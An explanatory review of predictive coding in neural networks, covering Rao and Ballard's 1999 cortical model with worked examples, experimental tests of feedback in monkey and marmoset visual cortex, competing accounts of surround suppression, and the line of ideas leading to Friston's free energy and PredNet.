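# Predictive coding in deep neural networks: from Rao and Ballard to PredNet, and what it shows about learned representations

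## What does "predictive coding" mean in a neural network?

In predictive coding, a network predicts its own input and uses only the part it failed to predict, either as the signal it passes on or as the signal it learns from. Communications engineers developed the idea in the early 1950s to save bandwidth. Neuroscientists applied it to the retina in 1982 and to the visual cortex in the 1990s, and machine-learning researchers began building deep networks around it in the 2010s. It appealed to them largely because a network that learns from its own prediction errors needs only pictures. The image-recognition networks that made deep learning famous also needed people to label huge numbers of pictures by hand. Not needing labels would matter less if the network learned worse representations, so the question is whether it learns better ones from prediction errors than from labels.

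An artificial neural network is a stack of layers, each made of many simple units. To compute its activity, a unit multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds it by a number called the connection's weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed as the activities change from input to input. The network's representation of an input is the internal pattern of activity that the input produces. Two photographs of the same face may produce similar patterns or very different ones, depending on the weights.

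Supervised training sets a network's weights using examples that people have labelled with the right answer. The network processes an image, a loss function measures how far the output is from the label, and training then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires knowing how much each weight affects the loss, including weights many layers from the output. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute this, starts from the error at the output and passes derivatives backward through the network, layer by layer. It works for any loss with usable derivatives, with or without labels, and much of what is called predictive coding relies on it.

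Labels may be a poor training signal. Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2016), in *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*, point out that a person often needs only one or a few views of an object to recognise it from other angles and in other light. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, add that features learned for classifying images tend to lack information that the classification did not require, such as colour or the number of objects. But a network that has to predict every pixel may spend most of its capacity on unneeded detail. They estimate that an image may hold thousands of bits of information, while a label that picks one of 1,024 categories holds 10.

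### Removing what is predictable

A row of seven pixels in a photograph might have brightness values 100, 103, 104, 107, 180, 183 and 184. A predictive coder could predict each of the five inner pixels as the average of its two neighbours and send only the difference. For the second pixel, the prediction is 102 and the difference is +1. The five differences are +1, −1, −35, +35 and +1. Where the picture is smooth, there is almost nothing to send. The two large differences mark the edge between a darker region and a brighter one.

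Huang and Rao (2011), in *Predictive coding*, give the general form, in which the prediction for a pixel is a weighted sum of the pixels around it, x̂₀ = Σ wᵢxᵢ. The best weights minimise the squared error over many pixels. In natural images, as long as noise is low, the differences between the actual and predicted values span a much smaller range than the original values. A receiver that has the weights can make the same prediction from the samples it already has, then add the difference to recover the signal. The same method works over time, with past values in place of neighbours. For video, the simplest predictor uses the last frame as its prediction of the next one. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Predictive Coding*, note that even this saves a lot of bandwidth when a few objects move against a still background.

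Either half of this scheme, the prediction or the error, could be called the representation. Spratling notes in *A Review of Predictive Coding Algorithms* that some engineers transmit the difference and drop the predictable part, while others keep the coefficients that generate the prediction, because similar signals have similar coefficients, and discard the difference as uninformative. Neural versions often contain both kinds of information. An error unit's activity is a prediction error, the difference between what the network predicted and what it received. A representation unit holds the network's current estimate, from which the network makes its predictions. Together with their connections, the representation units form a generative model, which produces the expected input from hidden causes such as an object and its position.

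### An architecture, a learning rule and an objective

Spratling counts five distinct algorithms called predictive coding, and N'dri, Gebhardt and colleagues complain in *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) that researchers use the term inconsistently. For artificial networks, most of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish between an architecture, a learning rule and a training task.

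As an architecture, predictive coding sends errors up from layer to layer and predictions down from higher layers to lower ones, which is called top-down feedback. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed this arrangement for the visual cortex in 1999. PredNet, the video-prediction network of Lotter and colleagues, is a deep-learning version in which each layer forwards only the deviations from its own predictions. The architecture doesn't specify how the weights are learned, and PredNet learns its weights by ordinary backpropagation.

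As a learning rule, predictive coding replaces backpropagation. The network has an energy, a weighted sum of the squared prediction errors over all layers, and lowers it in two stages. During the inference phase, the weights stay fixed while the activities adjust until the energy stops falling, and then the weights change. For example, in a chain of three units, the input is fixed at 1, the output is fixed at the right answer, 2, and both weights equal 1. The input predicts an activity of 1 for the middle unit, and the middle unit's actual activity, x, is the prediction for the output. The two errors are x − 1 and 2 − x. The energy, ½[(x − 1)² + (2 − x)²], is lowest at x = 1.5, where each error equals 0.5. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error at the unit it leads to times the activity of the unit it comes from, which is 0.5 × 1 for the first weight and 0.5 × 1.5 for the second.

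This procedure is attractive because every change is local. In backpropagation, as *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* explains, the update to a weight in one layer depends on activity in all deeper layers, and biological synapses are not thought to have access to that. In the chain above, the first weight changed using only the two units it connects. The right answer had already influenced the middle unit while the activities settled. Whittington and Bogacz (2017) built a supervised network on this principle in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*. Labels are optional, however. The algorithm in *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (2025) fixes only the input, starts all higher activities at small random values and lets them settle for a set number of steps.

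Networks that learn in this way are called predictive coding networks, or PCNs. *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning* (van Zwol, Jefferson and van den Broek, 2024) warns that some researchers also use "PCN" for networks that borrow their layout from predictive coding but learn their weights by backpropagation. PredNet is not a PCN in the stricter sense, which is the more useful one.

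Finally, predictive coding has an objective, which is to predict data that are missing or have not yet arrived. Any architecture can be trained to do this. In *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, Gornet and Thomson (2023) had a simulated agent walk through a Minecraft landscape with a cave, a forest and a river, and trained a network to predict the next image from the previous ones. Distances between images in the trained network's internal representation reflected how far apart the agent had stood when it saw them, although the network never received coordinates. The network was feedforward and trained by backpropagation, with no error units or inference phase. Van den Oord and colleagues also leave the choice of network open. Their contrastive loss rewards a network for distinguishing the true future from false candidates, so the network doesn't have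 to generate the future pixel by pixel. Millidge and colleagues see the same kind of objective in transformers that predict text, so if the objective were enough by itself, every large language model would count as predictive coding.

A model can therefore meet one description and fail another:

| Model | Do errors pass between layers? | Do activities settle before local weight changes? | Does it predict missing or future data? |
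|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Ballard's cortical model | Yes | Yes | No, it reconstructs the present image |
| PredNet, by Lotter and colleagues | Yes | No, it uses backpropagation | Yes, the next video frame |
| The supervised network of Whittington and Bogacz | Yes, but predictions run from input to label | Yes | No, it predicts labels |
| The navigation network of Gornet and Thomson | No | No, it uses backpropagation | Yes, the next image |

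In Rao and Ballard's model, "prediction" means that a higher layer predicts the activity of the layer below at the same moment, not in the future. Hogendoorn and Burkitt (2019), in *Predictive Coding with Neural Transmission Delays*, call this use of the word "somewhat unfortunate". Whittington and Bogacz's network places the input at the top and the label at the bottom, so its predictions run in the reverse of the cortical direction. According to Millidge and colleagues, a network that predicts from image to label can classify a new image in a single sweep, but its activities must settle before it can generate an image from a label. If predictions run from label to image, generation takes a single sweep and classification requires the activities to settle.

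Not everyone would accept all four rows as predictive coding. N'dri and colleagues define it as learning from or with sensory prediction errors that also shape the messages neurons exchange. They exclude spiking networks that predict the future without encoding errors, and by the same standard Gornet and Thomson's network would hardly qualify. *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity* makes a similar distinction. In predictive coding proper, an error directly alters the network's activity, while in that paper's own model it only changes the weights.

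These meanings need to be kept separate because evidence for one does not carry over to the others. If PredNet has excellent internal features, the cause could be the task of predicting the next frame, in which case a plainer network would do as well, or it could be the practice of sending errors upward. Distinguishing these explanations requires a comparison that keeps the task and changes the wiring. Lotter and colleagues built a control network of that kind, which forwards activities instead of errors. Neither outcome of the comparison would be evidence about local learning, which PredNet does not use.

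### How researchers judge a representation

The most common test is the linear readout. The researcher freezes the trained network, records its activities for many inputs and fits a linear model that predicts some property of the input from them, such as the angle of a face or the speech sound in a recording. The model is kept simple because a powerful one could do much of the processing itself, and its score would then reveal less about the network. A good score shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but a poor score doesn't show that it is absent, since it may be present in a form that a linear model can't read. Van den Oord and colleagues tested speech features on 41 classes of speech sound and got 64.6% with a linear readout, against 74.6% for a network of the same design trained on the labels. Adding one hidden layer to the readout raised accuracy to 72.5%, so most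 of the gap came from the form in which the network held the information. An untrained network with random weights reached 27.6%, and a readout score is hard to interpret without that baseline. Even a high score doesn't show whether the network itself uses the information.

Label efficiency measures how many labelled examples a classifier needs when it starts from the learned representation. It is the measure most relevant to the hope that prediction can replace labels. Lotter and colleagues took 25 faces that were not in PredNet's training data, each in 56 orientations, fitted a linear classifier to between 1 and 40 orientations per face and tested it on the rest. The same software had rendered both the test faces and the training videos, so success may not extend to photographs. The rival networks had learned to reconstruct images, not to match labels, so the test could show that one label-free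 method beats another but not how PredNet compares with supervised training.

Accuracy under noise and corruption is simpler to measure. Researchers add random noise or blur to the test images, or lower the contrast, and record how quickly the network's accuracy falls. The result holds only for the corruptions they tested, since a network that is robust to noise may still fail on blur. A network trained on noisy images also has an advantage unrelated to predictive coding, so a fair comparison trains both networks on the same images and reports their accuracy on clean images too.

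An adversarial attack is a small change to an input, often too slight for a person to notice, chosen to make the network err. The attacker usually finds it by using derivatives to compute which change to each pixel would raise the loss most. A successful attack reveals a real weakness, but a failed one may mean either that the network is robust or that the attack was too weak. These two explanations are especially hard to tell apart in predictive coding networks, because feedback loops and activities that update repeatedly until they settle can make the derivatives hard to compute. An attack designed for feedforward networks can therefore miss a weakness that a better-adapted attack would find.

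Brain alignment is how closely a network's representations match measured brain responses to the same stimuli. Some studies predict recorded responses from a network's activities, while others compare the general properties of its units with those of neurons. *Sensory cortex is optimized for prediction of future input* takes the second approach, using a feedforward network with one hidden layer, trained by backpropagation to predict the next 15 milliseconds of sound from the previous 200. The researchers varied the network's size and a penalty on its weights, and compared the resulting units with neurons in ferret auditory cortex. Across 55 settings, the better the network predicted, the more closely its units resembled the neurons in the spans of time and sound frequency they responded to (r² = 0.8). A control model that learned to reconstruct sounds from a few active units showed no such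 relation.

That is good evidence that the objective matters, but it is not evidence for anything else in the table. The network had no error units and no local learning rule, so its similarity to the ferret's cortex cannot show that the cortex has either. A close match to the cortex also does not make a representation more useful, and the ferret study did not test the network's features on any other task.

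## How does Rao and Ballard's model of the visual cortex work?

Some neurons in the visual cortex fire strongly in response to a short bar but barely fire when the bar is longer. Physiologists first described this effect, called endstopping, in cats and monkeys in the 1960s. Each visual neuron has a receptive field, the small region of the scene in which a stimulus can make it fire. Endstopping is odd because the longer bar covers the receptive field just as the short one did, and the extra length falls outside it, where a bar on its own would have little effect.

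Early accounts treated endstopped neurons as detectors of features such as curves, corners or the ends of lines. Rao and Ballard objected that these accounts do not extend easily to other parts of the cortex, where similar effects occur with other stimuli. In area MT, which processes motion, for example, some neurons fire less when the surroundings move in the same direction as the centre. In 1999, Rao and Ballard proposed that an endstopped neuron is an error unit, which fires less for a long bar than for a short one because a higher area can predict the long bar better.

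### Three levels and one cost

The model has three levels. Level 0 is the image. Level 1 stands for V1, the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Level 2 stands for V2, the next area. Level 1 has three modules side by side. Each receives a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, shifted by 5 pixels from its neighbour's, so the patches overlap. Level 2 is a single module that receives the output of all three and therefore covers 16 by 26 pixels. This gives it information from either side of the middle patch, which the middle module largely lacks.

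Each level-1 module has 32 representation units, and their activities form a list, r. The generative model turns these activities into a picture:

I = f(Ur) + n

Here I is the list of pixel values in the patch. Each column of the matrix U is a small picture belonging to one representation unit, and Ur adds these pictures together, each in proportion to its unit's activity. The function f either leaves the sum alone or squashes it into a limited range, and n is noise, meaning whatever the sum does not capture. Level 2 has 128 representation units with activities rʰ, and it treats level 1 as level 1 treats the image:

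r = rᵗᵈ + nᵗᵈ, where rᵗᵈ = f(Uʰrʰ)

The term rᵗᵈ is the top-down prediction. It is a prediction of level-1 activities, not of pixels.

Rao and Ballard derive both the activities and the weights from a single cost:

E = (1/σ²)‖I − f(Ur)‖² + (1/σ²ₜd)‖r − rᵗᵈ‖² + g(r) + h(U)

The first two terms of E are the squared errors at the image and at level 1, each divided by the variance of the noise the model assumes there. An error therefore counts for less where the model assumes more noise. The other two terms, g(r) and h(U), express prior assumptions about the activities and weights. In the endstopping simulations they were g(r) = αΣrᵢ² and h(U) = λΣUᵢⱼ², which keep activities and weights small. In later simulations Rao and Ballard used g(r) = αΣlog(1 + rᵢ²) instead. This penalty grows slowly once an activity is large, so it favours a few strongly active units over many moderately active ones.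 Given these assumptions, minimising E means finding the most probable activities and weights for the images. It also means finding the shortest code for the images, counting both the errors and the activities that produced the predictions.

During the inference phase the activities move downhill on E. When f leaves its input alone, as in the endstopping simulations, the rule is

dr/dt = k₁[(1/σ²)Uᵀ(I − Ur) + (1/σ²ₜd)(rᵗᵈ − r) − ½g′(r)]

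The first term raises a representation unit's activity if its small picture resembles the part of the image that remains unpredicted. The second pulls the activity toward the top-down prediction, the third pulls it toward zero, and k₁ sets the speed. Once the activities have settled, the weights change:

dU/dt = k₂[(1/σ²)(I − Ur)rᵀ − λU]

Each weight changes by the error at its pixel times the activity of its representation unit, minus a small decay, so the rule is local. However, the model uses the same weights in both directions, with U carrying predictions down and its transpose Uᵀ carrying errors up. A brain that worked this way would need two separate sets of connections with matching strengths.

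A case small enough to solve by hand has an image of two pixels, I = (2, 1), and one representation unit with weights U = (1, 0.5). Both variances are 1, f leaves its input alone, and there are no further penalties. The unit's prediction of the image is (r, 0.5r). The activity stops changing when

(2 − r) + 0.5(1 − 0.5r) + (rᵗᵈ − r) = 0, which gives r = (2.5 + rᵗᵈ)/2.25

If the top-down prediction is 1, r settles at 3.5/2.25, or about 1.56. With k₁ = 0.5, the value Rao and Ballard used, r starts at zero and reaches this value in three steps (1.75, 1.53, 1.56). The result is a compromise between 2, which the image alone would give, and 1, which the top-down prediction alone would give. The remaining errors are 0.44 and 0.22 at the two pixels, and 0.56 between level 1 and its prediction from above. If the top-down prediction is 2 instead, r settles at 4.5/2.25 = 2 and every error is zero.

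Although the image was the same both times, a better prediction from the level above silenced the error unit at level 1 and raised the representation unit's activity from 1.56 to 2. Whether a long bar "silences V1" in this model therefore depends on which kind of unit the electrode records.

With the poor prediction, the weights also change. Each increases in proportion to its error times the activity, so the two increases are in the ratio 0.69 to 0.35, and the small picture keeps its shape but grows stronger. If the weights reached U = (2, 1), an activity of 1 would both reproduce the image and match the top-down prediction. With the good prediction there is no error, so the weights don't change.

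### Bars, gratings and natural images

Rao and Ballard trained the network on patches from five natural images, filtered to imitate processing in the retina and the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex. After several thousand patches, the small pictures in the level-1 weights looked like oriented edges and bars. Many V1 neurons, called simple cells, respond most strongly to such shapes. The level-2 weights had become combinations of the level-1 features.

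The filters' match with simple cells depends partly on assumptions beyond prediction. In the first network, a fixed window faded each patch toward its borders, which helped keep the filters centred and compact. Without the window, the filters became compact when Rao and Ballard added the penalty that favours a few strongly active units.

To test for endstopping, Rao and Ballard showed the trained network dark bars of increasing length and recorded the 32 error units of the middle level-1 module, which compute r − rᵗᵈ. They counted a unit as endstopped if its average response to bars longer than 18 pixels was more than 50% below its peak response. Of the 32 units, 28 were endstopped. When Rao and Ballard removed the feedback from level 2, only 5 were, all with preferred orientations slightly misaligned with the bar. Without feedback, there is no prediction to subtract, so an error unit passes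 on the level-1 activity, which does not drop sharply as the bar gets longer.

In these simulations σ² was 1 and σ²ₜd was 10, so a top-down error had a tenth of the weight of an equal error at a pixel. Level 2 therefore can't have changed the level-1 activities very much, and most of the suppression must have come from the subtraction in the error units.

A long bar is easier to predict because contours in natural scenes, like those in the training images, tend to continue. Rao and Ballard checked this by picking random places in a set of photographs, finding the strongest local orientation at each, and correlating the patch there with patches shifted along that orientation. The correlation stayed positive for shifts of up to 50 pixels and was higher along the contour than across it. A network trained on such images learns that a piece of bar in each side patch usually goes with a piece in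 the middle. When the bar is short, the side patches contain no piece of it, so level 2 predicts too little in the middle. If this explanation is right, a network trained on pictures full of short isolated strokes should show much less endstopping. Testing this would have been a useful control, but Rao and Ballard did not report one.

Rao and Ballard also reported that the effect extends beyond bars. They trained a second network on ten images, with nine level-1 modules in a three-by-three grid, a squashing function for f and the penalty favouring few active units. One of its error units responded strongly to a grating, a patch of parallel stripes, in the centre of its field. Surrounding the patch with stripes of the same orientation cut the response by 85.3%, while stripes at a different orientation raised it 19.1% above the response to the centre alone. Among four textures made of small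 bars, the unit responded most to one in which the central bar stood out from its neighbours. Recordings from monkeys show the same pattern, though the model's results come from single units and are not population averages.

An error in the model can be negative, but a neuron's firing rate can't, so Rao and Ballard suggest that the cortex may use two populations of neurons, one for positive errors and one for negative ones.

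### Cooling and silencing V2

The model predicts that suppressed neurons in the upper layers of V1 should start responding again without feedback from higher areas, which physiologists can test. Rao and Ballard cited earlier experiments on anaesthetised monkeys in which inactivating higher visual areas had released neurons in lower areas from suppression by the surround. Their evidence that endstopping in V1 depends on such feedback was less direct. They compared their model unit without feedback to a cat neuron recorded while experimenters had inactivated layer 6, a deep layer of V1 rather than a higher area. A separate finding in squirrel monkeys, that layer 6 depends heavily on V2, provided the link to V2.

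Nassi, Gómez-Laberge and colleagues (2014) analysed a later test in *Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization*. They had implanted small metal loops beside V2 and the neighbouring area V3 in two macaques. Pumping chilled methanol through the loops cooled the tissue below 20°C and stopped it responding to visual stimuli. The researchers recorded from 64 single neurons and small clusters in V1 while the awake animals held their gaze on a point and gratings of different sizes appeared over the receptive field. With V2 and V3 cold, the average response to large gratings rose from 12 to 19 spikes per second, while the response to gratings of the size that evoked the strongest response barely changed.

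Cooling reduced suppression, as the model predicts, but the effect was much smaller than in the model. Nassi and colleagues used the same suppression index that Rao and Ballard computed for their bars, which is the drop from the peak response to the response at large sizes, divided by the peak. Cooling lowered the average index from 0.79 to 0.71. In the model, cutting feedback took 23 of the 28 endstopped units below 0.5, whereas the average site in the monkeys stayed far above 0.5. At low contrast the index fell from 0.71 to 0.68, a change that could have been due to chance.

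The gap does not refute the model, because the cooling left other feedback intact. Area MT was still active and also sends signals to V1, whereas the model has only one higher level, so removing it removes all feedback. Nassi and colleagues conclude that the effect has several sources, including feedback from V2 and V3, other areas, and horizontal connections, which link neurons within V1. In Rao and Ballard's simulation, however, feedback from level 2 produced nearly all of the effect.

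Cooling a whole area also disturbs everything else the area connects to. Nurminen, Merlin and colleagues avoided this in *Top-down feedback controls spatial summation and response amplitude in primate visual cortex* (2018) by placing a light-sensitive protein in V2 neurons of marmosets and shining a laser only on V1, where the feedback fibres end. The light silenced the fibres without affecting the cell bodies in V2. Suppression from the region just outside the receptive field nearly vanished (its index fell from 0.21 to 0.006), but suppression from farther out stayed at 0.58. Nurminen and colleagues had reason to expect this difference, since V2's feedback reaches only the nearer part of the surround and the fibres from V3 and MT reach the rest.

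Another of their results fits the model less well. When the stimulus just filled the receptive field, silencing the feedback reduced the response by 32% on average. An error unit that subtracts a positive prediction should respond more, or at least no less, once the prediction is gone. A representation unit could respond less if the prediction from above had been raising its activity. The recordings did not distinguish the two kinds of unit, and V2 feedback may do something other than carry predictions.

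There is also a negative result. In *Response modulations by static texture surround in area V1*, Hupe, James and colleagues injected GABA, which inhibits neurons, into V2 of anaesthetised macaques and recorded 70 neurons in V1. Rings of bars around the receptive field suppressed the response to a central bar as strongly as before the injection. The main change was a weaker response to the single bar in about 10% of the neurons. The injections silenced a strip of V2 only 2 to 4 millimetres wide, and anaesthesia may weaken feedback, so this experiment may have removed less feedback than the others did. Even so, the injections did not abolish the enhancement that occurs when centre and surround differ in orientation, which feedback produces in Rao and Ballard's second network.

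### Other explanations for the same suppression

Part of the suppression probably begins before the cortex. Neurons in the thalamus respond less to large stimuli. Nurminen and colleagues also point out that the earliest suppression in V1 appears in the layer that receives input from the thalamus. The other proposed explanations are all computations inside the cortex, and several reproduce endstopping without an error signal from a higher area.

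In sparse coding, a population of units represents each image with as few active units as possible. *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* (Zhu and Rozell, 2013) simulates a single layer of such units, which inhibit one another if their preferred features overlap. The unit whose feature best matches a short bar responds strongly to it, but a longer bar matches other units better, and they suppress the first. The layer has no V2 above it, yet some of its units are endstopped and some respond less to large gratings.

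Zhu and Rozell also compared the spread of suppression across 72 model units with recordings from cat V1. In both, most cells showed little suppression and a minority showed a lot. In Rao and Ballard's network, by contrast, 28 of 32 units were above the 50% mark. But their claim concerns only the neurons that send signals upward, and a general sample of V1 would mix these with other neurons. Studies also disagree on how common suppression is. Suppression averaged 0.79 at the sites that Nassi and colleagues recorded.

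Lian and Burkitt (2025) show in *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* that sparse coding and predictive coding have identical equations for one layer of causes when f returns its input unchanged and the weights are kept at a fixed overall size. Rao and Ballard had noted a version of this. Multiplying out Uᵀ(I − Ur) gives UᵀI − UᵀUr, a fixed drive from the image minus inhibition among the representation units. In the two-pixel example, the drive is 2.5 and the inhibition is 1.25r. A circuit could therefore reach the same activities either with separate error units or with representation units that inhibit each other directly, and measuring those activities would not reveal which it used. The 1999 model remains distinctive in its second step, which subtracts a higher area's prediction from level 1.

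Divisive normalisation replaces the subtraction with a division. A neuron's response is its own drive divided by the sum of a constant and the total activity of a pool of neighbours. If the drive is 60, the constant 1 and the pool's activity 1, the response is 60 / (1 + 1) = 30. A larger stimulus that leaves the drive at 60 but raises the pool's activity to 4 lowers the response to 12. Nassi and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their cooling data, and it accounted for about 90% of the variance. The model described the effect of cooling best when the pool shrank from 1.96 to 1.72 degrees of visual angle. But they assumed normalisation, so the good fit does not rule out subtraction. Nurminen and colleagues compared the two and found that a dividing surround fitted better than a subtracting one in 79% of their cells. That counts somewhat against a literal reading of r − rᵗᵈ, although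 Rao and Ballard argue that repeated subtraction among neighbouring neurons may produce responses that look like the result of division.

Normalisation describes responses but does not explain where the weights come from. A normalisation model can still draw on natural images. In *Cortical Surround Interactions and Perceptual Salience via Natural Scene Statistics* (2012), Coen-Cagli, Dayan and Schwartz fitted their model's parameters to patches of natural images. In their model, the surround affects the centre only to the degree that the two are statistically dependent. The continuity of contours can therefore explain surround suppression without any unit that signals an error.

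Michael Spratling's model keeps Rao and Ballard's error units but changes how they calculate error and where they sit in the cortex. It combines predictive coding with biased competition, a theory in which neurons compete to represent the input. Spratling (2011), in *A single functional model accounts for the distinct properties of suppression*, calculates each error by dividing the input by its prediction. His representation units correspond to the V1 simple cells that physiologists record, whereas Rao and Ballard modeled endstopped cells as error units. Each active unit reduces the input available to other units that share it, so suppression arises entirely within V1. The 2011 version used 32 oriented filters set by hand, but a later version learned similar filters from images.

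Spratling's model also weakens an argument for feedback based on timing. Rao and Ballard took the late arrival of some surround effects, 80 to 100 milliseconds after the stimulus appears, as a sign that feedback was involved. In recordings by Bair, Cavanaugh and Movshon (2003), surround suppression took 61 milliseconds to appear. Suppression from a second grating laid across the receptive field itself took 42.5 milliseconds in a similar experiment that Smith and colleagues published in 2006. Spratling's network has no higher area, yet it shows the same order, with surround suppression taking 2.90 steps and suppression from the overlaid grating taking 0.20, so a delay can arise just because competition takes time.

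| Account | What weakens the response to a long bar | Does it need a higher area? | Where do the filters come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Ballard | Subtraction of a top-down prediction | Yes | Learned from images |
| Sparse coding, Zhu and Rozell | Inhibition from units that match the long bar better | No | Learned from images |
| Divisive normalisation | Division by the activity of a pool | No, though feedback may widen the pool | Usually set by hand |
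| Biased competition, Spratling | Units reducing the input they share | No | Set by hand in 2011 |

Silencing V2 can help separate the first row from the others, and the results so far favour a mixture. Without additions, the single-layer models can't explain why near-surround suppression disappears when V2's fibres are silenced. But a loss of suppression does not show that the feedback was carrying predictions for error units to subtract. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model of the mammalian dorsal visual* (Klavinskis-Whiting, King and Harper, 2026) describes a network trained by backpropagation on films of natural scenes. Its first group of units predicts the next frame, and each higher group predicts the future activity of the group below. The groups exchange ordinary activity rather than errors. This network also showed surround suppression that depended on feedback,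 as it does in V1.

A sharper test would look for both error units and representation units. In Rao and Ballard's model, a long bar should silence the error units in the upper layers of V1 while nearby representation units keep firing. Cutting the feedback should make the error units fire again, without a comparable rise in the representation units' firing. None of the experiments above sorted its neurons into these two groups.

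### What the network learned, and what nobody had tested

Rao and Ballard's simulations showed that a network can learn visual features without labels, using a local learning rule, whether or not the cortex works this way. The network was trained only to reconstruct small patches of natural images. Its first layer learned oriented filters like those of simple cells, and its second layer learned combinations of them. Sparse coding had already produced such filters with a single layer. Rao and Ballard added a working hierarchy in which contextual information from the higher layer changed the signals in the lower one.

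Rao and Ballard examined representations from a very early stage of visual processing. The largest region any unit covered was 16 by 26 pixels, and they judged the features by their appearance and by the responses of the error units. They did not try to identify objects from the level-2 activities or to read out depth, and they did not test motion. Their equations can include another set of weights that predicts the next moment's activities from the present ones, but they left it out of the 1999 simulations because still images were enough to produce endstopping. They thought the same principle might account for the motion-sensitive neurons of MT, but considered it unclear whether it could explain the neurons farther up the visual pathway that respond to particular faces and views.

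## How did the idea reach deep learning between 1999 and 2016?

Rao and Ballard's 1999 network covered a few hundred pixels of a still image, while PredNet, in 2016, predicted whole frames of video. In the years between, researchers changed how a network calculates and weighs its errors, what it predicts, and how it learns its weights, though rarely all in the same model. Some of these changes revived ideas older than the 1999 model.

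### From the retina to the Kalman filter

In 1982, Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs proposed that cells in the retina predict the light at one point from the light around it and pass on only the difference. Such a cell fires for a bright spot on a dark background but barely responds to uniform light, as many retinal cells do. Huang and Rao describe how the theory also applies to dim light, where each receptor's signal is noisy. A good prediction then has to average over more neighbours, so the inhibition from the surround should become weaker and more spread out. Recordings from the eye of the fly showed this, although the effect was smaller than the theory implied. According to *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021), "predictive coding" originally referred to a form of efficient coding.

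The mathematician David Mumford extended the idea to the whole cortex in 1992. He started from the anatomy of the cortex, where an area that sends signals up to another nearly always receives signals back, and the two pathways begin in different cell layers. He suggested that the feedback carries templates, that each area fits these to its input, and that only the residual travels upward. Millidge and colleagues point out that this proposal contained most of the later theory, but Mumford ran no simulations.

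Rao and Ballard's first version, published in 1997, included prediction over time, which the 1999 simulations left out. Its update rule resembled the Kalman filter, a method from 1960 that engineers use to track moving things from noisy measurements. For example, a filter might predict that a ball is at position 10, with a variance of 4, while a camera measures 15, with a noise variance of 1. The filter moves its estimate by a fraction K of the error, where K = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 14. In fog the camera's noise variance might rise to 16. Then K = 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2 and the new estimate is only 11, although the error is still 5.

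### Friston's free energy and precision

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave the scheme a statistical foundation. Friston (2005), in *A theory of cortical responses*, derived it from variational inference, a general method for estimating hidden causes. An image u has causes v, such as objects and lighting. The probability of the causes given the image, p(v|u), is usually impossible to compute, because it requires adding up every combination of causes that could have produced the image. Variational inference uses a simpler distribution, q(v), and minimises the free energy:

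F = −ln p(u) + KL(q(v) ‖ p(v|u))

The first term is high when the generative model assigns the image a low probability. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the true distribution and is never negative. Adjusting q changes only the second term, so lowering the sum this way improves the estimate of the causes. Adjusting the weights can lower the first term, so that the model assigns higher probability to images like the ones it receives. The sum can be computed even though, in most cases, neither term can be computed on its own.

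If the noise at every level is Gaussian and q shrinks to a single best guess, the free energy becomes, apart from a constant,

F = ½ Σ (εₗ²/σₗ² + ln σₗ²)

where εₗ is the prediction error at level l and σₗ² is its variance. With fixed variances, this is Rao and Ballard's cost without its penalties on activities and weights, so the derivation changed little in the arithmetic.

Precision is the reciprocal of the variance, 1/σ², and precision weighting multiplies each error by its precision. For the ball, minimising (15 − x)²/1 + (x − 10)²/4 gives x = 14, and raising the camera's variance to 16 gives x = 11. The Kalman filter gives the same answers. Rao and Ballard's 1999 model divided each error by a variance, but it used one constant per level, so Millidge and colleagues overstate a little when they describe precision as absent from it. In Friston's version, the network learns the variances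 and stores them in the strengths of connections among its error units.

The logarithm in F penalizes large variances. Without it, a network could lower its free energy just by treating every error as unreliable. If the squared error at some level averages 9, then the average of ε²/σ² + ln σ² is 9 for a variance of 1, falls to a minimum of about 3.2 for a variance of 9, and rises to about 4.7 for a variance of 100. The learned variance therefore settles at the average squared error.

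Friston also treated each level's prediction as the prior for the level below, so the network learns its priors from data. And he allowed causes to interact, as they do when one object hides another. Adding features together cannot properly describe the resulting image.

Later work proposed that the brain pays attention to something by raising the precision of errors from it. Brown and Friston (2013), in *The functional anatomy of attention*, fitted models of this kind to magnetic recordings of brain activity from people who had been cued about where a target would appear. The data strongly favoured models in which the cue changed the gain of cells in the upper cortical layers. In the theory those cells signal prediction errors, but a change in gain does not itself show that they do. Millidge and colleagues raise two further problems with the proposal. A flickering strobe and a constant bright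 block of colour both attract attention, though one has high variance and the other low. Attention can also shift very quickly, whereas a learned variance changes as slowly as a weight.

For deep learning, the larger limitation was practical. Friston discussed the neural implementation in theory and left simulations to later papers. He later extended the scheme to handle change over time by giving each estimate a speed, an acceleration and so on. According to Millidge and colleagues, however, researchers have used such versions mainly to analyse brain-imaging signals. Millidge and colleagues also found little work on learned precision in large networks.

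### Dividing instead of subtracting

Spratling's networks use an algorithm, called PC/BC-DIM in *Predictive Coding as a Model of Cognition*, that computes the error by dividing the input by the prediction. A perfect prediction therefore gives an error of 1, not 0. Each representation unit then multiplies its activity by a weighted average of the errors it receives.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the image was (2, 1) and the unit's small picture was (1, 0.5). If the unit's activity starts at 1, the prediction is (1, 0.5) and both ratios are 2. The activity then doubles to 2 and stays there, because the prediction matches the image and both ratios are 1. Subtraction would need a step size, and too large a step could overshoot. Division also measures error relative to the prediction. A pixel that exceeds its prediction by 1 gives a ratio of 2 if the prediction is 1, but 1.01 if the prediction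 is 100. Activities that start positive stay positive, as firing rates must. An activity of exactly zero would stay at zero, and a prediction of zero would make the ratio infinite, so the algorithm adds small constants to prevent both.

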